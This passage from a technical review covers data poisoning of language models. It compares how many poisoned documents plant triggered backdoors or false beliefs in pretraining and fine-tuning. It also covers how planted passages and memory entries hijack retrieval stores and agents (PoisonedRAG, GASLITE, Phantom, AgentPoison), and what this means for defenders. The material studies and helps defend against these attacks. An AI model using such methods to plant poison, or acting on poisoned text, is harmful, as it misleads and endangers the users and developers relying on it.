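All these backdoors need a trigger. An attacker who wants people to get a wrong answer to an ordinary question, as in the retrieval attacks, has to change the model's answers even when no trigger is present. Zhang and colleagues tried this with 50 comparisons between products and 50 between facts, such as whether California is larger than Texas. For each comparison, they wrote 50 questions, used 40 to poison the corpus and kept ten for testing.

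The poisoned models favoured the attacker's side more often than clean models did, including on the unseen questions and after post-training. The measure was fairly lenient, because an attack counted as a success if the model assigned a higher probability to the attacker's answer than to the other prepared answer. The model did not have to write the false answer itself, but at least one model, with seven billion parameters, stated after post-training that Texas is smaller than California.

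The team tested beliefs only at a dose of 0.1 percent, so a much smaller dose might also work. If the poison for all 100 comparisons went into one model's training data, each comparison had about a million tokens. With 40 short questions per comparison, each exchange would have to be repeated hundreds of times to fill that space. Developers usually remove duplicate documents before training, which could delete much of this poison, but an attacker could presumably get around that by having a language model write more variants.

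Medical misinformation has succeeded in a much smaller amount. Alber and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data poisoning*, simulated an attack on The Pile, a widely used training corpus. Replacing 0.001 percent of the training tokens with false medical text made the resulting models more likely to spread medical errors. Gibberish survived post-training at the same fraction in Zhang and colleagues' experiments. In a corpus of 100 billion tokens, that fraction is a million tokens, or about 600 documents of the length Souly and colleagues used.

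Harmful responses to adversarial prompts rose by a modest 4.8 percent, according to *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review of medical language models. Some press coverage made the effect sound far larger. Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* said that the "entire training set becomes likely to propagate errors", which a 4.8 percent rise does not support. Most of the poisoned model's answers would have been no more harmful than before. In PoisonedRAG, five passages totalling a few hundred tokens changed the answer to a chosen question 97 percent of the time.

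Even so, a small rise in medical errors could harm many patients if enough people use the model, and no user would have to enter a trigger. The review describes the attack as cheap and technically simple. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on standard language benchmarks, so a hospital that chose a model by those scores would have no warning. Alber and colleagues caught 91.9 percent of the harmful responses by comparing the model's statements with a biomedical knowledge graph, a database of established relations between things such as drugs and diseases.

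## Why the count matters more than the fraction, and when it does not

Attackers need roughly as many poisoned passages in a retrieval store of thousands as in one of millions, and some backdoors take about the same number of poisoned documents however large the training set is. These two results have different causes. In a retrieval store, nearly all the clean texts are unrelated to the targeted question, so they never compete for a place in the top k results. In training, the model learns from every clean text, but hardly any of them contain the trigger, so they do little to weaken the backdoor.

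### The fraction that matters in a store

The owner of a store can still dilute the poison, but only with texts on the same subject. *Factual Yet One-Sided* (2026) therefore measures the poison fraction by topic. For each of 42 disputed topics, the study added two, four, five or seven poisoned documents to a store of 51,898. These documents were accurate, but each supported only one side. Seven per topic comes to 294 documents, or 0.56 percent of the store. To get its fraction, the study divides the number added for each topic by the number of argumentative documents on that topic, then averages over the topics. If a topic had three such documents before, adding seven makes the poison 70 percent of the texts likely to compete for retrieval on a question about it.

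### Why clean text does little against a trigger

Clean text without the trigger could still weaken a backdoor, because all training text adjusts the same weights in a language model. Souly and colleagues found little sign of this. Training a model of the same size on four times as much clean text made hardly any difference to the backdoor. This is probably because the clean text never contained the trigger, but their pretraining runs don't isolate that cause. A direct test would put the trigger in clean documents, follow it with ordinary text, and measure whether the attacker then needs more poisoned documents.

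Souly and colleagues suggest that the count also stays constant across model sizes because larger models learn from fewer examples, which might offset dilution by their extra clean text. They cite *Data Poisoning in LLMs* (Bowen and colleagues, 2024), which concluded that larger models are more susceptible to poisoning. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* reports higher success rates on larger models and suggests a different explanation, which is that larger models are better at retaining a rare association through post-training. Neither team has tested its explanation directly.

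The idea that faster learning offsets dilution assumes that clean text noticeably dilutes the poison, but the runs at a fixed model size showed almost no dilution. Without dilution, faster learning should have made 250 poisoned documents work better in larger models, but they worked about equally well at every size. Both effects may be small for a behaviour as easy to learn as producing gibberish. Or they may become noticeable only over the full 22-fold range of corpus sizes and cancel each other out.

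The count may also be a proxy for the number of gradient steps that include poison, though Souly and colleagues offer this only as a hypothesis. In their Pythia runs, poison made up 10, 25 or 50 percent of each poisoned batch, and a poisoned batch came at every step, every second step or every fifth. The spacing didn't change how many poisoned sequences the attack needed to succeed. With denser batches, the attack needed more poisoned sequences but slightly fewer poisoned steps. Each step averages over the whole batch, so a hundred similar sequences in a batch push the weights in much the same direction as ten would.

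When poisoned documents are scattered across the web, their number nearly equals the number of poisoned training steps. If 250 documents fall at random among Pythia's 143,000 batches, the chance that any two share a batch is about 20 percent. A larger corpus lengthens the gaps between poisoned steps without reducing their number. Clean training weakened the German backdoor only slowly, so longer gaps should weaken the attack only slightly.

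### The fitted equations

Souly and colleagues also looked for equations that give the ASR from *n*, the size of the training set, and β, the number of poisoned examples. They used symbolic regression, in which a program tries many combinations of basic mathematical operations and keeps a simple one that fits the data closely. For the fine-tuned Llama model, it found

ASR = 0.86 · *n*^(−0.86^β)

The term 0.86^β shrinks by 14 percent with each added poisoned example. As it approaches zero, *n* raised to that power approaches 1, so the size of the set matters less and less. With 20 poisoned examples, 0.86^20 is about 0.049. The equation gives an ASR of 0.86 · 1,000^(−0.049), or about 0.61, in a set of 1,000 examples, and about 0.49 in a set of 100,000.

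To get back to 0.61 in the larger set, the attacker has to add enough examples to bring 0.86^β · ln *n* down to its earlier value. The number of extra examples is

Δβ = ln(ln 100,000 / ln 1,000) / ln(1 / 0.86) ≈ 3.4

The table compares this with what he would need if the poison fraction determined success.

| Examples in the set | Fitted ASR with 20 poisoned | Poisoned examples for 61%, by the equation | Poisoned examples at a constant 2% |
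|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 61% | 20 | 20 |
| 10,000 | 55% | 21.9 | 200 |
| 100,000 | 49% | 23.4 | 2,000 |

The number of extra poisoned examples needed is the same whether the attacker starts with 20 or 50, because β does not appear on the right-hand side of the equation. That number grows extremely slowly, with the logarithm of the logarithm of *n*. By the equation, an attacker would need only about nine more poisoned examples for a set of a trillion examples than for a set of 1,000, but the formula was fitted to sets of 1,000 to 100,000 and is no evidence about a set that large.

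The exact values deserve little trust. The Llama equation can never give an ASR above 86 percent, yet one of the team's own models complied with 96 percent of harmful requests that carried the trigger. For the German backdoor in GPT-3.5-turbo, the equation is

ASR = (2 / *n*)^(0.9^β)

This passes 80 percent at about 32 poisoned examples in a set of 1,000 and at 37 in a set of 100,000. The actual runs passed it at between 50 and 90. Rounding may explain the difference, since a base of 0.94, which also rounds to 0.9, would give 54 and 63. Changing the base from 0.9 to 0.94 therefore changes the result more than making the training set 100 times larger.

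The equation for Pythia is 0.0047^(0.37^β), which does not include *n*. β seems to count fully poisoned batches rather than single sequences, because the formula gives 90 percent at β = 4 and the attack succeeded after about four such batches. The three checkpoints used for this fit differed only fourfold in the amount of clean text, so a dependence on *n* as weak as Llama's could easily have gone unnoticed.

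Souly and colleagues warn that many functions behave similarly over the range they tested. Slightly different data, or a different list of permitted operations, could have produced different equations.

The equations also treat all poisoned examples as equally effective, but some work much better than others. Muhamed, Diab and colleagues (2026), in *Pick Your Poison*, fine-tuned a Llama model with eight billion weights in three backdoor settings. Within each setting, they changed only which poisoned examples they used, keeping the number of them, the clean data and the trigger the same. The ASR ranged from 3 to 80 percent. Experimenters usually pick poisoned examples at random, so an attacker who chooses well may need fewer than the published counts.

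### Clean data can strengthen the poison

In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found cases where adding clean data made an attack work, instead of leaving it unchanged or slightly weaker, as we would expect if clean data hardly mattered. They told Qwen3-8B, an open model, to answer only in German and had it continue number sequences for a user called Michael. The resulting lists contained numbers and no German words. A fresh copy of the model fine-tuned on 5,000 of these lists still answered everyone in English, including Michael. When they added 100,000 lists that the original model had written for other users, the fine-tuned model answered Michael in German 72 percent of the time and never did so for anyone else.

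With the training set fixed at 30,000 lists, the share of German answers peaked at 58.7 percent when 30 percent of the lists were poisoned and fell to zero when all of them were poisoned. Longer training does not explain this, because the model still answered in English after the same number of steps on the poisoned lists alone. Even 20 times as many poisoned lists produced at most 4 percent German answers.

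Clarke and colleagues explain this with a small regression model. In the poisoned lists, the number task and the name Michael always occur together, so training can link German to either. It favours the task, which has the stronger features. The clean lists show the same task without German, which leaves the name as the better predictor. In their equation, the share of the trait that the model shows when it meets the trigger is

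*L* = 1 / (1 + *c*/*n*ₚ + *c*/(*a* + *q* · *n*꜀))

where *n*ₚ and *n*꜀ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples. The value of *q* runs from 0, when the clean examples are unrelated to the poisoned ones, to 1, when they involve the same task. The constants *a* and *c* represent how strongly training resists linking the trait to the task and to the trigger.

With the researchers' illustrative values, *a* = 50 and *c* = 1,500, the equation gives 3 percent for 5,000 poisoned examples with no clean data. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises the result to 76 percent. With the same clean data but only 100 poisoned examples, the result is 6 percent, so clean data cannot replace the poison. In the experiments, Qwen3-8B needed about 500 poisoned lists among 100,000 clean ones. The equation cannot reproduce some results, such as Gemma, a small open model from Google, learning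 the German backdoor from 50,000 poisoned lists with no clean data.

The effect also appears without hidden signals in number lists. In another experiment, the poisoned examples gave Michael obsolete names for American birds. Training on such names can make a model write as if it were the 19th century. With 600 of these examples, Qwen3-8B wrote this way in at most 10 percent of its answers to Michael. Adding 20,000 examples with current bird names raised the rate to 71.9 percent.

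The team did not test pretraining, but attackers probably can't rely on this there, because the clean examples had to resemble the poisoned ones. When the researchers replaced the clean number lists with general instructions, the German answers disappeared. A fine-tuning set is more likely to contain similar clean examples, since it may have thousands of exchanges in one format. Pallakonda and colleagues also relied on matching clean examples for their hidden tool call, but only to keep the backdoor tied to its date.

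### Goals without a trigger

Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, planted a fondness for Catholicism that needed no trigger. They found that 2,000 poisoned examples with 3,000 clean ones worked as well as 4,000 with 6,000, so the effect depended on the percentage of poisoned examples rather than their number. Clarke and colleagues cite a similar result by Schrodi and colleagues (2025), who almost stopped a hidden trait from passing between models by taking a quarter of the training data from a model without the trait.

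The attacker's goal may also be to make the model worse in general. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* studies this damage, measured as the relative rise Δ in perplexity on clean text. In the study's training runs, the damage roughly followed a power law in the poison fraction ε:

Δ ≈ *C* · ε^*a*

The researchers expected the exponent *a* to be 2, because a trained model sits near a minimum of its loss, the error that training reduces. If a small fraction ε of poison shifts the weights by an amount proportional to ε, the loss rises with the square of that shift, since the slope of the loss is zero at a minimum. They proved that this holds generally when the loss changes smoothly with ε. Their runs gave exponents that were not whole numbers, so something in real training must break the smoothness assumption.

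The researchers propose that rare but informative examples are responsible, and they work through the idea in a simplified regression problem. A parameter *q* sets how common extreme values are in the data. The exponent relating damage to the poison fraction is *q*/(*q* + 2) if the number of data points grows in proportion to the number of weights, and 2 − 2/*q* if data is far more plentiful than weights. For *q* = 4, the exponents are 0.67 and 1.5, so cutting the poison fraction to a tenth would reduce the damage about fivefold in the first case and thirtyfold in the second. The researchers hypothesize that this problem reflects what happens in actual language models, where their fitted exponents shifted with model size and training time. With any positive exponent, however, a fixed number of poisoned documents does less general damage as the corpus grows.

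### A rule for telling the cases apart

These results suggest that the count of poisoned texts matters more than their fraction for narrow, triggered goals that clean data does not contradict, and less for diffuse goals and facts that clean data states often. Suppose *m* poisoned texts teach the model what the attacker wants and *r* clean texts teach it something incompatible. The share that matters is then *m*/(*m* + *r*), and enlarging the dataset lowers it only if the new texts add to *r*. The attacker also needs *m* to be large enough for the model to learn from the poisoned texts at all.

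The next table shows this calculation for 250 poisoned documents, assuming that one clean document in 100,000 states the fact the attacker wants to overturn.

| Clean documents in the corpus | Clean documents stating the fact | Poisoned share for the fact | Poisoned share for a trigger nobody else uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 100 | 71% | 100% |
| 100 million | 1,000 | 20% | 100% |
| 1 billion | 10,000 | 2.4% | 100% |

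Retrieval fits the same pattern if *r* is the number of genuine passages that compete to be retrieved for the question. The gibberish and German backdoors also fit, with *r* close to zero. When the poison targets a general fondness or general quality, nearly every clean example adds to *r*, so the share that matters is close to the ordinary poison fraction.

The backdoor that Rando and Tramèr planted through preference data may be an exception. It has a trigger, but according to Clarke and colleagues it failed when less than about 5 percent of the data was poisoned. The clean preferences favour refusing harmful requests, so they may contradict the poisoned ones. But the threshold was measured in a dataset of one size, where the count and the percentage change together, so we can't tell from it whether the count or the percentage matters.

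### False facts against true ones

The claim about facts is the hardest part of the rule to confirm. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) continued pretraining four Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 7 billion weights, on text about 52 well-established facts. They varied the share of statements that were false, such as that Marseille is the capital of France. The models gave the false answer to 5 to 9 percent of the questions when 10 percent of the statements were false, 27 to 33 percent when 50 percent were, and more than 55 percent when 90 or 100 percent were.

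Every run had 12,000 steps, so runs with a larger share of false statements also had more of them. When all the statements were false, the models' preferences shifted visibly after about 1,000 steps. When 10 percent were false, the models had trained on about 1,200 steps' worth of false statements by the end of the run, yet few answers had changed. If only the count mattered, that run should also have shown a clear shift. This suggests that true statements in the same data weaken the effect of the false ones, though the comparison is rough because the researchers do not quantify the early shift.

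Another of their results counts against the rule. Concrete facts common in ordinary text shifted more than specialised ones, although they must have appeared far more often in the original pretraining data. Yan and colleagues had suggested the opposite, that a model is harder to sway on subjects its pretraining covered at length.

In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) also trained models to prefer falsehoods to very familiar facts. They continued the training of eight models on text that included 1,000 false statements about each target country's capital. The models then preferred the false capital to the true one 95.8 to 100 percent of the time. With 500 false statements per country, two small models still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases. The original pretraining data had probably named Paris as the capital of France many thousands of times, yet 1,000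 later false statements were enough to reverse the preference.

These findings fit the rule if it counts only the clean text that a model sees alongside the poison or after it. Both teams added falsehoods to models that had finished pretraining, so the original true statements were no longer in the training data to correct the weights. In ordinary pretraining, true and false statements are mixed together, and the true ones should protect a common fact better. A direct test would keep the number of false statements fixed and vary the number of true ones, but neither team did this.

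The pretraining study by Zhang and colleagues already includes suitable material for such a test. Clean text often answers its 50 factual comparisons but seldom answers its 50 comparisons between products, such as Citroën and Renault. If the rule holds, an attacker will need more poison for the factual comparisons as the corpus grows, but not for the product comparisons. The study used only one corpus size, so its results can't confirm this.

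A statement does not seem to gain much advantage just from being true. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) trained models on data that contradicted itself. When the false data followed a single coherent rule, the models did not filter it out, whatever their size or architecture. The paper concludes that models keep false material when it is consistent or learnable. If so, clean text would protect a fact by repeating it, and a false claim would be at little disadvantage as long as the attacker kept it consistent.

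A model can also learn a false claim without a trigger when little else in the data addresses it. Tian and Rizoiu trained a Qwen3.5 model on data that included 100 passages from Facebook posts, which made up 1.76 percent of the tokens. The passages said that police had arrested more than 180 people for arson during Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, when police had in fact charged 24 people over deliberately lit fires. The model asserted arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers about the fires, compared with 1 of 36 after training on neutral text. A trigger may matter mainly because it guarantees that no clean text contradicts the attacker. However, the experiment used only one amount of training text, so it does not show whether 100 passages would be enough in a larger dataset.

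Direct answers also overstate how much poisoning changes a model's use of a fact. Tian and Rizoiu had the models answer yes-or-no questions about groups of cities, and a fixed procedure picked a capital from the answers. Training on the falsehoods raised the share of picks that matched the false capital by only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points. The amount of poisoned data needed to change a model's answers is therefore not a reliable estimate of the amount needed to change its decisions.

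### What a constant count means for defenders

Doubling the training corpus halves the poison fraction, but a developer should expect almost no protection against a triggered backdoor from doing so. Souly and colleagues point out that a larger corpus even helps the attacker, because there are more places to plant the same few hundred documents.

Screening rules based on percentages also miss such attacks. The largest model in that study was trained on 260 billion tokens, which would be 260 million documents if each document had 1,000 tokens. A rule that ignored any group of similar documents below 0.01 percent of the corpus would ignore groups of up to 26,000, about a hundred times as many as the attack used. Reviewers checking documents at random would need to read about 3.1 million to have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of the 250 poisoned ones. To be useful, a screen has to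 detect features that a few hundred documents have in common, such as a rare string followed by similar text, however small a fraction of the corpus those documents make up.

Keeping a smaller share of the available data makes poisoning harder, because only documents that enter training can affect the model. If a developer keeps one web page in ten and poisoned pages pass the selection no more often than others, the attacker has to publish about 2,500 pages to get 250 into the corpus. Relaxing the selection to enlarge the corpus weakens this protection.

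Clarke and colleagues' results also create a problem for developers who buy fine-tuning data from several suppliers. A developer might train a test model on each supplier's data separately and look for odd behaviour. In the number-list experiment, this test would have missed the poisoned lists, because the backdoor appeared only after the researchers mixed them with clean ones. The developer also needs to test the model trained on the full mixture.

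Adding clean text is most promising for facts that an attacker is likely to target, such as the safety of a common medicine. If the rule holds, more correct documents on that medicine will lower the poisoned share that matters, as long as they appear alongside the poison or after it. Developers can't do the same against an unknown trigger, because they don't know which string the clean documents should contain.

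## Comparing the budgets for the same reach

Five passages make up 0.00019 percent of the texts in a store of 2,681,468, and 250 documents make up 0.00016 percent of the tokens used to train Souly and colleagues' 13-billion-parameter model. These fractions are close only by coincidence, and one is a share of texts while the other is a share of tokens, so they don't show that a store and a pretraining corpus are about equally easy to poison. In the MS-MARCO store, the same five passages would be 0.00006 percent of the texts. For the smallest model, the same 250 documents were 0.0035 percent of the tokens, about 60 times the MS-MARCO share. The retrieval attack worked about as well in both stores, and the pretraining attack worked about as well on both models.

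The same edited page can make up very different fractions of different datasets. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) puts Wikipedia at 0.067 percent of the documents in a modern pretraining corpus. A poisoned Wikipedia article's share of that corpus is therefore about 1,500 times smaller than its share of a store built from Wikipedia alone. The attacker can't tell from either share whether a passage from the article will rank in the top k, or how many other documents in the corpus contradict it.

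The counts of 5 and 250 can't be compared directly either, because five passages change the answer to one question in one store, while 250 documents plant one behaviour that appears whenever any user of the model enters the trigger. We have to compare how much poison each route needs for the same reach.

### Where the two counts cross

Suppose an attacker wants to change the answers to *Q* questions in *s* separate stores and needs *p* passages for each question. He has to plant *p* · *Q* · *s* passages. A training attack takes *B* documents, however many prompts contain the trigger and however many companies use the model. The two counts are equal when

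*Q* = *B* / (*p* · *s*)

Poisoning a pretraining corpus with 250 documents takes as many items as poisoning one retrieval store for 50 questions at five passages each, or for 250 questions at one passage each. An attacker with more target questions than that would need fewer items in pretraining.

Counting tokens instead of documents moves the crossover a long way, because the pretraining documents, which total 420,000 tokens, are much longer than the retrieval passages. The false text in a PoisonedRAG passage is about 30 words, or 40 tokens, and a copied question might add 20, so 60 tokens per passage is a reasonable assumption. Five passages then total 300 tokens, in line with the "hundreds of tokens in total" that Zou and colleagues report. The last row of the table uses 100-word passages, the limit in DenialRAG.

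| Passages per question | Assumed tokens per passage | Questions covered by 250 items | Questions covered by 420,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 60 | 50 | 1,400 |
| 1 | 60 | 250 | 7,000 |
| 1 | 130 | 250 | about 3,200 |

These figures also assume that every planted passage gets into the store and stays there, that no passage helps with a second question, and that every attack succeeds. At one passage per question, CorruptRAG succeeded about 65 percent of the time on the newer group of models, so 250 passages would change about 160 answers. An attack on one question can also work on other wordings of it, since PoisonedRAG still worked on most questions after GPT-4 had reworded them.

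The number of stores can matter as much as the number of questions. If ten companies keep separate stores and the attacker has to plant text in each one, 250 items cover only five questions, with five passages per question in each store. If all ten copy the same public web page, the attacker plants the text once and *s* is 1.

*B*, the number of poisoned documents a pretraining backdoor needs, is the least certain value. Poisoning with 250 documents makes a model write gibberish after a trigger, which is little use to someone who wants a particular wrong answer. The agent backdoor that survived post-training used about 500,000 documents, though the true minimum may be much lower. If *B* is 500,000, the crossover at five passages per question rises from 50 questions to 100,000.

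The choice between one passage and five may also depend on the defence. *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) still tests with five poisoned texts per question. Its detector looks for words that strongly influence the model's answer and recur in several of the retrieved texts. At its most sensitive setting, it caught more than 90 percent of PoisonedRAG attacks on nearly all of six small models. A more balanced setting caught over 80 percent and raised a false alarm on about 13 percent of clean questions. A single passage can't create this repetition by itself, so an attacker who expects such a detector has a reason to plant only one, even if five would work better without the detector.

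Covering many possible prompts also does little for the attacker if nobody types them. The number of answers he changes is roughly the number of prompts users send that match his attack, multiplied by the success rate. If users ask each of 50 targeted questions 100 times a day, they send 5,000 matching prompts a day. A backdoor triggered by a rare string can in principle work on an unlimited number of prompts, but ordinary users will not type the string.

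### One passage for many questions

The crossover calculation assumes that each passage serves one question. An attacker who knows the retriever's weights can do better, because he can write a passage whose embedding is close to those of many questions at once. If the retriever scores passages by multiplying embeddings, the average score of a passage *T* over *m* questions is

(1/*m*) · Σ f(*Q*ᵢ) · g(*T*) = [(1/*m*) · Σ f(*Q*ᵢ)] · g(*T*)

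The term in square brackets is the average of the question embeddings, so the best passage is the one that scores highest against this average. The average lies close to every question if they are all about one museum, but it may not lie close to any if they cover museums, tax law and football. An attacker with varied targets therefore groups similar questions and writes one passage per group.

Zhong, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages*, used this method with passages of 50 tokens. They started from an ordinary passage, replaced its tokens one at a time to bring it closer to a group of sample questions, and tested the resulting passages on questions the attacker had not seen. The table shows how often at least one planted passage reached the top 20 for questions from Natural Questions.

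| Retriever | 1 passage | 10 passages | 50 passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 84.2% | 98.1% | 99.4% |
| Contriever, further trained on MS-MARCO | 0.5% | 52.5% | 80.9% |
| ANCE | 1.0% | 14.7% | 34.3% |
| DPR, trained on several question sets | 0.0% | 10.6% | 28.3% |
| DPR, trained on Natural Questions | 0.0% | 3.8% | 18.8% |

With 500 passages, every retriever returned a planted one for at least half of the questions. The size of the store again mattered little. The researchers added the 50 passages made for Contriever and Natural Questions to other stores. At least one of them ranked in the top 20 for 100 percent of the questions on HotpotQA's 5.2 million texts, and for 69.6 percent on a collection of 8,600 texts, where the poisoned share was about 600 times larger.

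These passages consist of unnatural text with no particular meaning. When Zhong and colleagues made each passage begin with a fixed piece of misinformation, the success rate on Contriever fell from 84.2 to 11.7 percent with one passage and from 98.1 to 59.6 percent with ten. They measured only whether the passage was among the results. Zou and colleagues found that the original kind of passage could be retrieved but could not steer a model to a chosen answer.

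The attack also fails without the weights of the targeted retriever. Passages made for one retriever reached the top 20 results less than 0.5 percent of the time on a closely related retriever, and never on retrievers from other families. Inserting 50 passages had no effect on BM25 keyword search.

### How far ten or a hundred passages go

In *GASLITEing the Retrieval*, Ben-Tov and Sharif (2024) tested nine retrievers on the 8.8 million passages of MS-MARCO and concluded that Contriever is a poor guide to other retrievers. Contriever scores a passage by multiplying its embedding with the question's, without first scaling them to the same length. An attacker can therefore write a passage with an unusually long embedding, which scores highly against almost any question. Retrievers that compare only the direction of the embeddings don't have this weakness. Contriever is the default retriever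 in PoisonedRAG, although that attack did nearly as well with two others.

Ben-Tov and Sharif's attack, GASLITE, plants passages made up of the attacker's message followed by 100 tokens tuned to the retriever. They count the attack as a success when a planted passage reaches the top ten results, and they tested it at three degrees of reach.

For a single known question, one passage ranked first every time on all nine retrievers. Attackers without the retriever's weights can append the question to their message. This put the passage in the top ten for 31 to 96 percent of the questions, depending on the retriever, even though the message was unrelated to the question.

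When the questions were all about one concept, such as Harry Potter, the attacker saw a sample of them and the attack was tested on others. Averaged over eight concepts, ten passages reached the top ten for more than half of the unseen questions on six of the nine retrievers. On the Contriever models, one passage was enough to do this for every unseen question. Copying sample questions into the passages had worked fairly well for a single question, but in this test it failed on every retriever except Contriever.

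When questions could be on any subject, 100 passages reached the top ten for only 5 to 20 percent of unseen questions on most retrievers. The researchers also calculated how an ideal passage would do, using each group's average embedding instead of searching for text that matches it. This suggests that more passages would help, although even an ideal attack has to cover a wide range of subjects.

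An attacker often needs to reach only the questions about one concept. In one test, Ben-Tov and Sharif advertised an invented phone brand to people asking which phone to buy. Ten ordinary advertisements never reached the top ten results. After tuning, at least one of the ten passages reached the top ten for 76.2 percent of unseen questions. The iPhone appeared in the results for 75 percent of the same questions, but about 115,000 passages mentioned it or Apple.

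Whether a retrieved passage changes the answer is much less well tested. Ben-Tov and Sharif inserted ten passages with a negative message about Harry Potter into the text of the seven novels and loaded the result into OpenWebUI, a popular chat application. They reused passages from the MS-MARCO experiment, which had been prepared for a different store and different questions. The retriever placed a planted passage in the top three for 13 of 20 questions about the character (65 percent), but GPT-4o-mini gave a negative answer to only seven (35 percent). With so few questions these rates are rough, but they show how far a retrieval rate can overstate an attack's effect on answers.

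Both measures are called attack success rate, so readers can easily miss the difference. *RAGPart & RAGMask* (Pathmanathan, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues, 2025) counts an attack as successful whenever the retriever returns at least one poisoned document. *PoisonedRAG*, by Zou and colleagues, uses the same Natural Questions store but requires the false answer to appear in the reply. When used alone, the retrieval part of the PoisonedRAG attack filled all five places but produced the false answer only 3 percent of the time. It would have scored 100 percent under the rule in *RAGPart & RAGMask*.

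Geng, Wang and colleagues (2025) do measure the replies in *UniC-RAG*. With 100 passages in stores of millions of texts, their attack succeeded on more than 90 percent of 500 to 2,000 questions on varied subjects. At 2,000 questions, that is 20 questions per passage. PoisonedRAG, at its usual five passages per question, would need 10,000 passages for the same list. If the ratio of 20 held for larger numbers, 250 passages would cover 5,000 questions, 100 times the first crossover figure of 50.

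But all the questions get the same outcome, such as a refusal to answer or a link to the attacker's website. Geng and colleagues point out that earlier attacks usually aim for a different wrong answer to each question, and a passage shared by 20 unrelated questions could hardly contain 20 convincing falsehoods. Their method also keeps the groups equal in size, because a passage works less well when its group is too large.

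Geng and colleagues' 90 percent is higher than the 5 to 20 percent in GASLITE's broadest test at least partly because their attacker chooses the questions in advance and fits the passages to them, while Ben-Tov and Sharif tested questions that the attacker had never seen. The two teams also used different retrievers and measures. An attacker who wants to spoil the answers to a fixed list of common customer questions is closer to Geng and colleagues' case, and one who wants to disrupt a general search engine is closer to GASLITE's broadest test.

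### Passages that wait for a trigger

A retrieval attack can also work like a backdoor. The attacker writes a passage that the retriever ranks highly for any question containing a certain word, and only for those questions. *Phantom* (Chaudhari, Severi and colleagues, 2024) did this with one passage in a store of more than eight million. Its triggers were names that people use anyway, such as Netflix, Amazon or LeBron James.

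The researchers tuned the first part of the planted passage to score high for questions containing a trigger name and low for the same questions without it. Repeating the name was not enough to get the passage retrieved. The rest of the passage contained instructions for the model, with extra tuned tokens for models that would not otherwise follow them. In the main tests, which used the Contriever retriever and retrieved five passages per question, the planted passage missed the top five for 0 to 10.7 percent of questions containing the name.

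When the aim was a negative opinion of the named company or person, the attack worked on 80 to 96 percent of questions across four small models, which never gave such opinions without it. When the aim was a refusal, it worked on 67 to 100 percent, but this is weaker evidence of the attack's effect because some of the models often said they did not know even without it. For questions about Spotify, one model refused 57.3 percent of the time without the attack and 66.7 percent with it.

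Each test had only 25 questions per trigger, although the team repeated it three times. The attacker also knew the weights of the retriever and, for the tuned versions, of the answering model. The researchers also ran a small demonstration on NVIDIA's ChatRTX, a program that answers questions about files on the user's own computer. They did not know its retriever, but one document was enough to turn its answer about the Xbox negative.

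For this kind of attack, the number of questions doesn't affect the crossover point. One passage in a store covers every question that contains the name, just as 250 pretraining documents cover every prompt that contains the trigger. Only the number of separate stores matters, and the two routes require the same number of poisoned items at 250 stores. A company that wants to damage one rival's reputation in a handful of shopping assistants would target far fewer stores than that.

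*AgentPoison* (Chen, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) attacked agents that look up past experiences before they act. Its trigger is a short string, found by search rather than taken from a common name, that moves any request containing it to a part of the embedding space with no genuine entries. The planted entries lie there too, so they have almost no competition, which is much the same reason a trigger helps in training.

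AgentPoison planted 20 entries among 23,000 for a driving agent, four among 10,000 for a question-answering agent and two among 700 for an agent that handles health records. The paper's abstract says that less than 0.1 percent of the entries were poisoned, but two in 700 is 0.29 percent. The abstract also gives an average success rate above 80 percent, which refers to retrieval. The planted entries made up everything the agent retrieved in 81.2 percent of cases, and the harmful effect, such as a collision, followed in 62.6 percent.

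Even the second figure may be too high. In one set-up, the health-record agent took the attacker's action in only 7.7 percent of the cases where retrieval had succeeded, yet the researchers recorded the harmful effect in 68.9 percent of all cases. Some of those effects probably came from ordinary failures, but the paper doesn't report how often they occurred in unattacked agents.

AgentPoison's reach is also limited by its trigger, a string that the attacker has to search for. Users will not type it by accident, as they would a brand name, so the attacker has to get it into their requests. The search requires a retriever's weights, but the strings it found often worked on other retrievers too, including one that OpenAI offers only as a service.

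An agent that saves its own experiences may add poisoned records to its memory itself. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) reports an average success rate of 76.8 percent for MINJA, an attack that uses only ordinary requests to make an agent store malicious records, which it later retrieves for another user. *MemoryDojo* (2026) tests an attacker who adds text once, to something the agent reads in a single session. If the agent saves that text to memory, it can affect every later session, so a single piece of poisoned text can reach more sessions the longer the memory lasts.

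### The three routes side by side

The next table puts the main budgets together. Token figures marked "est." rest on the passage lengths assumed above or on simple division.

| Route and study | Count | Fraction | Tokens | Goal and success | Reach | What the attacker needs to know | Tested in a finished system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval: Zou and colleagues | 5 per question | 0.00019% of texts | 300 (est.) | Chosen wrong answer, 97% | One question, one store | The question | Yes, with older models |
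| Retrieval: Ben-Tov and Sharif | 10 | 0.0001% of texts | Over 1,000 | Message in top ten, over 50% on six of nine retrievers | Questions on one concept, one store | Retriever weights, sample questions | Only in a 20-question case study |
| Retrieval: Geng and colleagues | 100 | Under 0.01% of texts | Not given | One shared outcome, over 90% | 500–2,000 chosen questions, one store | Retriever weights, the questions | Yes |
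| Retrieval: Chaudhari and colleagues | 1 | About 0.00001% of texts | Not given | Negative opinion, 80–96% | Questions with one name, one store | Retriever weights, often model weights | Yes, with small models |
| Fine-tuning: Souly and colleagues | 100 | 10% of examples | Not given | Complying with harmful requests, 96% | All users who enter the trigger | Format of the examples | Yes, with no later training |
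| Fine-tuning: Pallakonda and colleagues | About 1,000 | 24–56% of examples | Not given | Hidden tool call, often 90% or more | All requests dated 2026 | Everything, since he trains the model | Yes |
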